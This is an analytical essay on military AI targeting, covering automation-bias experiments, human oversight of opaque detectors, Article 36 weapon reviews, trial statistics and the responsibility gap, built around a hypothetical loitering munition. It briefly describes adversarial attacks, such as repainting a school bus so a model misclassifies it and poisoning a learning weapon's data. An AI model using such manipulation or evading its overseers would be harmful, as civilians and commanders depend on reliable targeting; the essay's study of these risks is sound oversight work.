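The scheme is meant to produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. An operator can err by accepting bad advice (misuse) or rejecting good advice (disuse). Chen and colleagues stress that transparency should not always raise trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. Evidence that a new display increases trust is therefore not enough to show that the display is good.

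How to display uncertainty is less settled. People misjudge extreme probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it takes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Some studies that Chen and colleagues review found that people reason better with frequencies, such as "5 of every 14 or 15 detections are civilian", but others found no such benefit. Chen and colleagues also advise designers to present military outcomes as chances of success, because people take larger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. That may be sensible for a supply convoy, but it seems dangerous for an attack, because "finds 95% of armoured vehicles" is a success figure that leaves out the 5 civilian detections.

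### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

A good display helps only if the operator is watching it. Puscas reports that people cannot keep their attention on a process in which nothing happens for hours, and that selection and training help only partly. One expert she interviewed described command centres where nothing happens until something suddenly does, and operators then struggle to make sense of it even with a good interface. More reliable automation makes this worse, because supervisors are less likely to notice when it fails or to be in practice at taking over. Human-factors researchers call this the automation conundrum.

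Designers can give operators tasks, such as searching for particular objects, exploring anomalies or answering prompts about the system's status. Endsley told Puscas that meaningful work is what keeps people engaged. But the munition's developers deliberately removed the meaningful work of examining every vehicle, because an army that wanted its operators to do that would have bought a remotely piloted drone instead.

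Bad displays have contributed to disasters with much older software. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Puscas, an overly complex display made the crew think the aircraft was descending towards them, and they trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much to challenge its identification. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery had ten seconds to veto the system's decisions, and their displays were confusing and sometimes wrong.

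Puscas cites engineers who think that a simple screen often hides a system's complexity from its user without reducing it. Explanations can also cause problems. They take time to read when operators have the least to spare, can reinforce a mistaken understanding of how the system works, and can persuade operators to accept outputs they should be checking. She also raises the possibility that if a system were fully explained, the person who received the explanation would bear all the blame for an error.

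### Experiments with more transparent displays

The US Army tested the transparency levels in simulations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), each participant directed a group of uncrewed vehicles on eight missions at each of three levels of display transparency. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. In three out of eight missions, the first plan was wrong because the agent lacked information such as the commander's intent or a new intelligence report. A participant who always accepted the first plan would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

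Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. This is encouraging, because the participants had to catch the agent's mistakes as well as follow its good advice. But when the agent erred, the participants had the information it was missing, and a clearer account of its plan made it easier to compare the two. The munition's operator can't make a similar comparison, because he has no separate report telling him that the object on the screen is a hay baler.

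A review by the same Army research group, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes a second experiment. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They used four displays: the first showed level 1 information, the second added the main motive behind the robot's actions, the third added predictions, and the fourth added the robot's uncertainty about its own information. With the third display, participants better understood the robot's reasoning and what it would do next, with no increase in workload. Adding uncertainty brought no further gain. The effects were modest, with displays accounting for roughly 6% to 10% of the variation in understanding and trust.

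In the experiment closest to the munition's case, published in 2014, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested a target classifier with fighter pilots. The pilots classified objects from text alone, then with the software's suggestion, and then with the suggestion plus the sensor values behind it and their uncertainty. They made the most correct classifications with the fullest display and trusted it most, but they also took longer to decide than with text alone and reported a slightly higher workload. Pilots with minutes to spare might accept the delay and extra work in return for better accuracy, but someone watching the munition dive would not have the time.

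A fuller explanation can also lead to worse decisions than a brief one. In 2016 Julia Wright and colleagues, also working with the Army laboratory, had participants guide a convoy with advice from a route-planning agent that was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants rejected more of the wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason for its suggestions than when it gave none. When the agent also stated how old the underlying report was, performance fell and automation bias rose again. The report's age was relevant, but participants could not easily tell what it implied for the route, and many seem to have deferred to the agent as a result.

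### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

DARPA's explainable AI programme funded many user studies, in which most participants took part online and unsupervised. According to the retrospective by the programme's managers, people preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting them could also reduce performance.

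In a well-known 2021 experiment with less favourable findings, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, with or without an explanation. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

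Suppose, for example, that an analyst reviews the 14.5 detections expected from the surveillance version of the detector and confirms 70% of them, regardless of whether they are correct. The software then adds heat maps, and she confirms 80%, still regardless of correctness. On average, she confirms about one more armoured vehicle and wrongly confirms about half a civilian vehicle more. Civilian vehicles still make up 34% of her confirmed targets, though she probably feels better informed.

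The findings from DARPA and from Bansal and colleagues are less contradictory than they look. An explanation can expose an error if the user can check it against something she knows. A heat map that highlights an empty field is obviously suspicious, but one that highlights the long metal arm of a hay baler looks like good evidence of a gun barrel. Errors with plausible explanations are likely to be common for a detector, because it tends to confuse things that look alike.

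Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in pictures and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could make them more prone to automation bias than no introduction at all. Participants' responses also depended on whether the adviser was described as highly competent or merely tested.

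Time pressure is the other danger. The opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports a recent University of Pennsylvania study in which people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time and became more confident as they did so. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a wrong answer.

The tendency to accept plausible advice probably carries over from these experiments to combat, though the exact percentages probably don't. The Army's display experiments relied largely on university students, and the larger studies on online workers or the general public. Soldiers train on their equipment for months, know what its failures look like and answer for their decisions, all of which should make them more careful than someone judging beer reviews for a small fee. But they are also tired, frightened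 and under orders, and combat often allows far less than 30 seconds. The experiments may also understate how often operators would miss errors, because the agents were wrong about a third of the time and participants quickly learned to watch for mistakes. Research on vigilance suggests that operators would catch a smaller share of the errors made by a weapon that works nearly every time. Helldin's pilots show that a better display can still help professionals who have time to use it.

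Favourable comments from users are weaker evidence, because people also liked the explanations that failed to improve their decisions. Hou (2020), in *IMPACT*, reports that military experts in a joint exercise liked a targeting aid built around a model of trust.

Armed forces do make such mistakes in practice, though the public accounts leave out details that an experiment would record. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a case that CNN reported in September 2026. An American analyst working with AI produced a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to board the ship and had aircraft in the air before somebody found the error. Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias, but nobody has disclosed how the analyst used the software, so carelessness could also explain the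 mistake.

### Is human oversight of an opaque system an illusion?

Officials often answer worries about military AI by promising that a person will decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. But according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, he also said that AI tools had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds, which makes his promise less reassuring.

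In *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues that nobody really understands the inner workings of the AI systems used in war, so their human overseers effectively cannot tell what the systems are doing. His argument centers on an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what a person can understand of it before a weapon fires. An overseer who approves an output without knowing what goal the system was pursuing has exercised little control. Maoz proposes research into the systems' inner workings, including mechanistic interpretability and methods that neuroscientists developed to study human intentions.

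A reply on the online forum LessWrong, *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, accepts the case for interpretability research but argues that oversight does not depend on it. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk missile needs to know how well it performs, how it fails and the rules for its use, but not how its guidance algorithm works. She is accountable for using the missile on the basis of that knowledge. The reply argues that learned models should meet the same standard. Engineers would test every component of a targeting system under the conditions of use and against deliberate attempts to defeat it, then publish the error rates. The system would also have to outperform the human process it replaces.

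The civilian-share calculation supports the reply, because the commander got her most useful number from two test results and a traffic count, without examining how the network works. The comparison with the Tomahawk is weaker than it looks, however, because engineers can read the missile's guidance rules but depend mainly on test results for a learned model. Understanding how the model works would therefore be most valuable where the battlefield differs from the tests.

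The reply's main example is the 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The preliminary investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, and the United States has not disclosed whether AI helped select the target. If it did, neither an explanation of the model nor its error rate on current pictures would have revealed the mistake, because the data was already wrong when it reached the model. The reply proposes a simple check to flag any target whose information is too old. According to Keating, Palantir, which makes the US military's Maven targeting software, has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations.

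Reporting from Gaza raises a different difficulty for the reply. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, as Keating recounts, reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that proposed people as targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. If that is accurate, publishing an error rate does not ensure that anyone checks the system's proposals, so somebody must also turn it into a rule. For the munition, such a rule might forbid a launch whenever the expected civilian share exceeds a ceiling that the commander's superiors have set, or whenever the last traffic count is more than an hour old.

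Training has similar limits. Puscas quotes an Army psychologist who concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Good training would teach crews where the system is weakest and let them experience its failures in simulation, which is about the only way to see enough of them. But it can't keep people alert for hours. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, and the Defence of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition by making decisions, so officers who spend their careers deferring to software may never acquire the judgement to overrule it. Their argument rests on military theory, without data, but it is consistent with the loss of manual skill among people who supervise automation.

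In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose moving the human role earlier, by having commanders direct autonomous systems as they direct people under mission command. In this approach, which many Western armies practise, a leader states the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and leaves the execution to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues argue that close control over every action assumes a simple machine and a supervisor with time to spare. Their proposal fits the munition fairly well, because the commander's real decisions are the area, the duration, the target class and whether to launch at all. But a human subordinate who sees a family on a tractor understands that the order was not meant to include them. The munition only applies its threshold, so the commander has to anticipate such cases when she sets the limits.

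Her trust in a subordinate would also rest on having seen him do the job. For the munition, the equivalent is relevant test results, which an army may not have. An analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that the US Department of Defense does not appear to be developing the tools it needs to assess the accuracy of its AI-enabled systems, let alone predict it. If that is right, the commander's 95% and 1% figures might come from a test range in another climate, with no count of false detections for any place like her valley. She could still do the calculation, but she would have no good reason to believe the answer.

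## How can lawyers review a weapon whose reasoning they cannot inspect?

The commander can't run her own trials, so her confidence in the munition's error rates depends on what other people checked before the army issued it. The legal review is the main stage at which someone outside the engineering team has to do that checking. But the reviewer is usually a lawyer, who can't interpret a learned model any better than its engineers can.

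### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The United States and Israel have not, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

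The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, derives a duty to review weapons from the Geneva Conventions as well, because they oblige states to ensure respect for IHL. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a review before a weapon enters service, but not the earlier reviews that Article 36 requires during study and development.

In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the ICRC recommends reviewing a weapon at the design stage, again as engineers build and test prototypes, and in any case before the state signs a production contract. Early objections can save years of spending on a weapon that the state could not lawfully use. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review before the purchase and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. For example, if a second army wanted to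 use the munition in a desert, trials in green farmland would leave much about its performance there unknown.

The treaty does not say who should conduct the review. Some states have standing committees, while others could leave it to a single official. Buchan thinks that even a field commander with a legal adviser could conduct a review, but doubts that they would have the technical knowledge for complex AI. Reviewers have to understand how engineers trained the model and what the test results mean, so they need experts to consult. Boulanin and colleagues note that states without an arms industry may have few such experts in government.

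The ICRC and Buchan put the reviewer's questions in much the same order:

1. Does Article 36 apply? The munition is plainly a weapon. The surveillance version of its detector may need a review too, because Buchan counts software that informs targeting as a "means of warfare" even if a human makes the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review the surveillance version.
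2. Does a specific rule prohibit or restrict the weapon? Such rules exist for poison, blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, but not for learned models.
3. If no specific rule applies, would the weapon's normal or expected use break a general one? A weapon must not cause superfluous injury or widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. Its users must be able to direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. The reviewer does not have to consider every possible misuse.

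A reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, ask for changes or approve it with conditions. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. Its reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. These conditions go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. Practitioners told Boulanin and colleagues that conditional, or "yellow-lighted", approvals are becoming more common, notably for autonomous weapons.

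Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 estimate in The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* that Buchan repeats. States that have joined the protocol can ask each other about their procedures, but no state has to publish its findings. SIPRI's (2017) guide to national procedures covered nine countries and relied on their own answers to a questionnaire. Buchan notes that this secrecy makes people doubt whether states conduct rigorous reviews, or any at all. Article 36, an advocacy group named after the provision, argues that national reviews are not enough to deal with autonomous weapons.

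### Test results in place of a specification

Opacity matters most for the general rule that users must be able to direct a weapon and limit its effects. For some older weapons, measurements are enough to show whether they meet this rule. In 2007 the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because it scattered too widely for anyone to aim it at specific targets in Zagreb, which was reason enough whatever the details of its design.

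The munition can hit whatever it dives at, but the reviewer has to judge how it chooses its targets, because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike (ICRC, 2026). Under the ICRC's guide, she should obtain a full technical description and examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism. This munition's description would contain no targeting rule for her to read, so she has to rely largely on test results. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record at distinguishing civilians from combatants "may be more luck than judgement".

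States have not agreed on what results would be good enough. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time could pass, and the practitioners they consulted said it depends on the case. It also depends on the kind of failure. Missing 5% of armoured vehicles might be acceptable, but mistaking 5% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones would mean 25 false detections among the 500 in the commander's valley. Some participants in the UN talks want to compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers, while others think machines should meet a higher standard.

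Reviewers also disagree about how much they must assess. One view, shared by the United States, is that almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, and that the user is responsible for respecting distinction, proportionality and precautions. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that this division of responsibility works for autonomous weapons. The munition's engineers set its threshold long before the commander saw it, and a badly chosen threshold could make lawful use impossible in most of the places where she would want to launch it.

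### Does the law require reasons?

Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* that a fully opaque weapon probably cannot comply with international humanitarian law. They say autonomy is most useful to armies where people react too slowly or the enemy jams communications, and such places tend to be cluttered, changeable and hostile. Nobody can write rules for recognising everything a weapon might meet there, so engineers use learned models and can no longer see why the weapon acts as it does.

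International humanitarian law is based on the assumption that people can foresee what their weapons will do. The proportionality rule, for example, requires an attacker to weigh the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" against the advantage "anticipated". The reviewer has to foresee whether the weapon will reliably distinguish civilians, and the commander has to foresee how weather, bystanders and countermeasures will affect it. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that opacity makes many of these obligations difficult or impossible to meet.

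The weakest step in Kwik and Van Engers's argument is the inference that an opaque weapon's behaviour cannot be foreseen, because a weapon can be predictable without being explainable. They come close to accepting this when they discuss the commander. They want her to have a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in her situation, but do not expect her to analyse an algorithm while lives are at stake. They suggest that knowing how the weapon's inputs relate to its outputs would probably be enough, and good testing could provide much of that knowledge.

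They also acknowledge that IHL does not require perfect accuracy and that a single malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful. Their conclusion covers only "fully opaque" systems, and the munition may not be one, since its engineers can at least measure which parts of a picture change the score.

The recommendation to build in interpretability during development is more persuasive, because engineers can then still fix the problems they find and warn users about the rest. The American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war show what can happen otherwise. A later inquiry found that the developers had not looked hard enough for the system's weaknesses, so the crews did not know about them.

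Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues for giving explainability priority in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He says that legality in war often turns on the explanation someone gives for an action, and applies this to three principles:

- **Distinction.** A commander has to make an honest judgement, based on the available facts, about whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. She can't do this if she doesn't know which facts led the software to propose him as a target.
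- **Proportionality.** Military advantage depends on strategy and changes from day to day. If a model weighs it against civilian harm in a way that she cannot see, she loses control of the judgement without knowing how much she has lost.
- **Precautions.** Verifying a target is difficult if she does not know what information made it a target.

Sullivan's argument fits decision-support systems better than the munition. It assumes that a model gives the commander a conclusion that she must accept or reject. The munition looks for one kind of object and doesn't weigh advantage against harm, so she has to judge proportionality herself before launch. His argument would be much stronger against a munition that targeted people and had to infer from their behaviour whether they were fighting. A farmer digging a ditch and a fighter burying a mine can look the same from the air, and a high test score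 would not show that the model could tell their intentions apart.

On the opposing view, a weapon's legality depends on whether it performs reliably, regardless of why it does. Boulanin and colleagues describe a purely effects-based reading of IHL, under which armies may use any combination of people and machines if the expected and actual effects are lawful. Another reading holds that IHL also requires human beings to make certain judgements. The text of Article 36 gives the effects-based reading some support, because it concerns the weapon's use and does not mention the reasons for the weapon's behaviour. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, has high hopes for explanation but notes that it would not change a weapon's underlying capacity to distinguish civilians from combatants.

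Babic and Cohen (2023), writing about civilian regulation in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather face the trade-offs directly. In war, the trade-off could be between an interpretable detector and an opaque one that leads to fewer civilian deaths. Kwik and Van Engers admit that this makes the right balance hard to find.

For a weapon that attacks only objects such as tanks, the performance view seems closer to the law. But the reviewer must then rely almost entirely on tests, so the view is convincing only if the tests are convincing.

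### How many trials would be enough?

The reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence that the munition misidentifies fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. In the commander's valley, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would cut the civilian share of detections from 34% to 5%, which still leaves a 1 in 20 chance that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle.

The army drives civilian vehicles past the camera, and the detector misidentifies none of them. If the true misidentification rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The reviewer looks for the rate at which this chance would be only 5%:

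$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 2.996. If the true misidentification rate were higher than $p$, a run with no misidentifications would happen less than one time in 20, so $p$ is the 95% upper bound. Getting $p$ below 0.001 takes $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.999$ trials without a misidentification, which rounds up to 2,995. If there is a single misidentification, many more trials are needed.

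| Claimed misidentification rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good weapons. A detector with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the reviewer's limit, would complete 2,995 trials without an error only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so only 74% of the time. To reject fewer good detectors, an army has to run a longer test and allow a few errors.

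Limits on use can replace a lot of testing. If the reviewer allows launches only where there are no more than 50 civilian vehicles for every 10 armoured ones, a misidentification rate of 1 in 100 gives the same 5% civilian share, and 299 trials without a misidentification would support that rate. The limit saves almost 2,700 trials, but it works only if commanders know how much traffic there is.

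### How a clean run can mislead

The formula requires independent trials, and few test ranges have 2,995 different civilian vehicles. Suppose the army has 60 and drives each past the camera 50 times, for 3,000 passes without an error. If the detector always treats a given vehicle the same way, these count as only 60 trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 5% instead of 0.1%. Changes in angle, distance and light make the repeat passes somewhat informative, so the right bound is between the two. A reviewer who sees only "3,000 trials, no errors" can't tell where in that range it falls.

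Distribution shift is a problem even if every vehicle is different. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 drove past in haze and the rest in clear weather. The bound for the whole trial is 0.1%, but for haze alone it is just under 10%. The trial gives no bound for sand, which it did not include. The 0.1% bound applies only to a battlefield with the same mix of conditions as the trial.

Boulanin and colleagues report that some states argue computer simulation can cover many more situations than physical testing. Simulation is also cheaper, but simulated haze may differ from real haze in ways that affect the detector. Technical experts accept that nobody can model every relevant variable.

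The inference is even weaker against an enemy who looks for the cases that the detector handles worst, because the formula treats the vehicles in the trial as a random sample of those the munition will meet. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that a model mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. Even if only one paint pattern in a million had this effect, anyone who found it could use it repeatedly.

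Ordinary camouflage can increase the danger to civilians without changing the misidentification rate. Suppose the munition misidentifies only 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, but the enemy covers its armour with nets and the share that the detector finds drops from 95% to 19%. The expected number of false detections is still 0.5, but the number of correct ones falls from 9.5 to 1.9, so the civilian share of detections rises from 5% to 21%. The reviewer's figure would be accurate, but her approval could still be a mistake because she had not asked how well the detector finds hidden armour.

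### When does an updated weapon need a new review?

These results apply only to the version that the army tested. The ICRC's guide calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed one, and when new evidence about its performance emerges. Buchan would require one only for a material change. Software that defends a state's networks would need a new review if it gained the ability to attack the enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. He rejects reviewing AI weapons continuously throughout their lives, but Australia intends to review autonomous weapons from inception through their time in service.

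Retraining is difficult to classify. If engineers add 10,000 new pictures and train the munition's detector again, its stated function is still to find armoured vehicles, but probably every weight is different. The new version may be better on average and still misidentify a tractor that the old one ignored. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states and experts would require a new review when an update changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects how IHL applies. They add that what this means in practice remains debatable.

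One practical way to decide when to reopen a review would be to run the old and new versions on the same recorded footage and compare their decisions vehicle by vehicle. An average can barely move while many individual decisions change, as Kuturin and colleagues found with their image detector. The reviewer would reopen the case if the new version misidentified any civilian vehicle that the old one had ignored. Replaying footage costs far less than driving thousands of vehicles around a range, but it can't reveal failures in conditions that nobody recorded.

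Frequent updates also make it easier to pass by luck. A version with a true misidentification rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. If a supplier submits 20 such versions, each to a fresh set of trials, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same test vehicles is worse, because engineers can correct the particular mistakes they saw without otherwise improving the detector. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

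This problem is most severe for weapons that keep learning after deployment, because their weights may change after every mission or even during one. Strictly, each change resets the count of clean trials to zero. The Homeland Security Newswire opinion article *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (September 2026) argues that approval loses much of its meaning once such a weapon operates in conditions absent from its tests, and that an enemy could distort the data it learns from. The article does not identify any weapon that already adapts to battlefield data, so its warning is about future weapons.

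Several governments have told the UN talks that a weapon must not be able to learn to exceed the limits its commander has set. Boulanin and colleagues observe that learning within those limits has had less attention than it deserves. The rule would clearly forbid a munition from teaching itself to search outside its 10 by 10 km area. A munition that stayed inside the area but gradually came to treat tractors as armoured vehicles would not obviously break the rule, but would be at least as dangerous. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which can also change after approval.

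The simplest response is to freeze the model's weights before the review and keep them frozen until the next one. Kwik and Van Engers accept that this makes a weapon less adaptable. It also helps the enemy, because a type of camouflage net that defeats the frozen detector will keep working until the army releases a new version.

Staged approval recovers some of that adaptability. Units bring footage back from operations, engineers retrain the model at base, and the new version goes through replay, fresh trials and review before anyone uses it. The reviewer can also start by approving the weapon only for limited conditions, such as open country with almost no traffic, and widen the approval as results come in. For this to work, the army has to find out what each munition hit, because if it counts every dive as a success, the retrained model will learn to repeat its mistakes.

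When there is still little evidence, the reviewer can restrict how the weapon is used. Buchan suggests requiring direct human control for as long as an AI weapon operates, or limiting it to defensive purposes or to stable and predictable environments. The Gaza border was one such environment. According to Kwik and Van Engers, it was well mapped and relatively static, and as of 2021 it was the only place where Israel's Guardium, an uncrewed ground vehicle, operated autonomously. If none of these restrictions is possible or adequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

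### What explanation adds to testing

Suppose two detectors each complete 2,995 trials without error on the same muddy range. One responds to the shape of a vehicle and the other mainly to the churned ground around it. The trial results are the same for both because every civilian vehicle happened to be on tarmac. If engineers compute heat maps for the tanks that each detector found, the second detector's maps may highlight the mud. The engineers can then photograph a tractor in a muddy field and test whether the detector classifies it as a tank.

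In the radar study by Li and colleagues, a reviewer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the network that relied most on background clutter. Salmanowitz expects explanations to help reviewers catch such reliance during simulated tests, by showing which cues a weapon recognised and which it prioritised. Kwik and Van Engers compare this to an exam in which students must show their reasoning, so that the examiner can tell whether they understood the question.

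But the comparison with an exam overstates how reliable current methods are, since a heat map can be wrong about what the detector used. If a map looks suspicious, the reviewer has good reason to ask for another trial, which will show whether the suspicion was right. A reassuring map is much weaker evidence, and the reviewer should not accept fewer trials because of it.

Explanations are still useful because no army can test everything. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three seasons make 60 combinations, which would require 179,700 clean trials at 2,995 each. If the maps suggest that the detector relies on the ground, the reviewer can order full trials on sand and snow first and exclude untested combinations from the approval.

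## Is it wrong to use a weapon that nobody can explain?

Suppose the munition passes its review. Its detector did well in thousands of trials, and the reviewer has restricted the munition to terrain that the trials covered, but the engineers still cannot say why the detector scores one object above another. A commander may lawfully launch it. Many people would still object that it is wrong to kill with a device whose workings nobody understands. Philosophers and campaigners have made this objection in several ways, and some versions depend less on explanation than they seem to.

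### What the commander has to know

One version concerns the commander's own knowledge:

1. Nobody may launch an attack without good reason to believe that it is permissible.
2. A commander who does not know why a weapon picks its targets has no good reason to believe that it will pick permissible ones.
3. Therefore she may not launch a weapon that nobody can explain.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is doubtful, because people often have good evidence that something works without knowing why. The philosopher Alex John London made this point about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. London concluded that careful evidence of accuracy can also justify relying on an opaque medical model.

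Commanders need the same kind of evidence about a weapon that doctors need about a drug, which is evidence of how it behaves, but they need more of it and it is harder to get. Patients usually consent to a treatment and stand to gain from it, unlike a farmer who drives into a weapon's search area. An enemy will also adapt by changing its camouflage, whereas a headache does not adapt to aspirin. And an army may never learn what a munition hit, while doctors see their patients again.

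Insisting on an explanation could also lead to more deaths. Suppose the army could buy a readable detector that mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones, while the opaque detector mistakes 1%. Both find 95% of armoured vehicles, and the area contains 50 civilian vehicles and 10 armoured ones. The readable detector would lead to a civilian vehicle being hit in about 9.5 of every 100 launches, compared with 5 for the opaque one.

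Suppose that some launches take place on ground where the opaque detector misidentifies 20% of civilian vehicles and nobody has noticed. There, it would hit a civilian vehicle in 51 of 100 launches. If users of the readable version could foresee and avoid such problems, the opaque version would still be safer overall as long as fewer than about one launch in ten took place on such ground. The choice therefore depends on how often armies fight in conditions they wrongly believe they have tested.

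The comparison also assumes that the army would strike in any case. If the alternative is to wait for a piloted drone or not to attack at all, the opaque detector's advantage over the readable one does not justify using it.

### Responsibility gaps

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what happens. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, nobody can say in advance what it will do, so neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to deserve the blame.

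The munition's weights do not change after launch, so only part of Matthias's argument applies. He also calls neural networks black boxes, because people can only find out what a network has learned by testing it, but a manual can include the test results. A commander who reads that the detector misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles, and launches the munition among 500 of them, knows the risk and is responsible for taking it, much as a driver who speeds past a school is responsible for hitting a child he never saw. Matthias expects a responsible person to be able to explain her own intentions and beliefs, and the commander can do that without understanding the detector.

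The responsibility gap returns when the manual omits a weakness or describes it wrongly. If haze triples the error rate and nobody had reason to suspect it, nobody is to blame for the extra deaths. Matthias discusses a similar case, a program for detecting lung cancer that its makers have set to give false alarms rather than miss a tumour. He does not blame the programmer for the false alarms if the program's limits are known, because society has accepted a risky technology for its benefits. That reasoning applies poorly to war, where much of the risk falls on people outside the society that accepted it.

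Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns the gap into a case for prohibition:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If a truly autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, nobody can. Its programmers and its commander did not determine what it chose to do, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
3. Therefore using such weapons is unethical.

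The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the part of Sparrow's argument about punishment the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He stipulates that it made no error and had reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. The attack can therefore be explained, but Sparrow still finds nobody to blame. His example concerns future machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. He writes that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. The munition is much closer to these than to his aircraft.

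Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, but think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, with a "blank check". This would give victims somebody to hold to account. But it would mean little if the general who accepted responsibility didn't know how often the weapon hits the wrong target, so he would need the same information about error rates that the commander needs.

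### What does an army owe the people it harms?

Sparrow also argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* draws a related idea from civilian rules on automated data processing, which require that people can understand how a system works and that anyone it harms receives an explanation as part of the response. The organisation thinks a similar legal requirement for autonomous weapons would prohibit some kinds of system. In a podcast, though, Article 36 said that users need to understand a weapon's effects but do not all need to be programmers.

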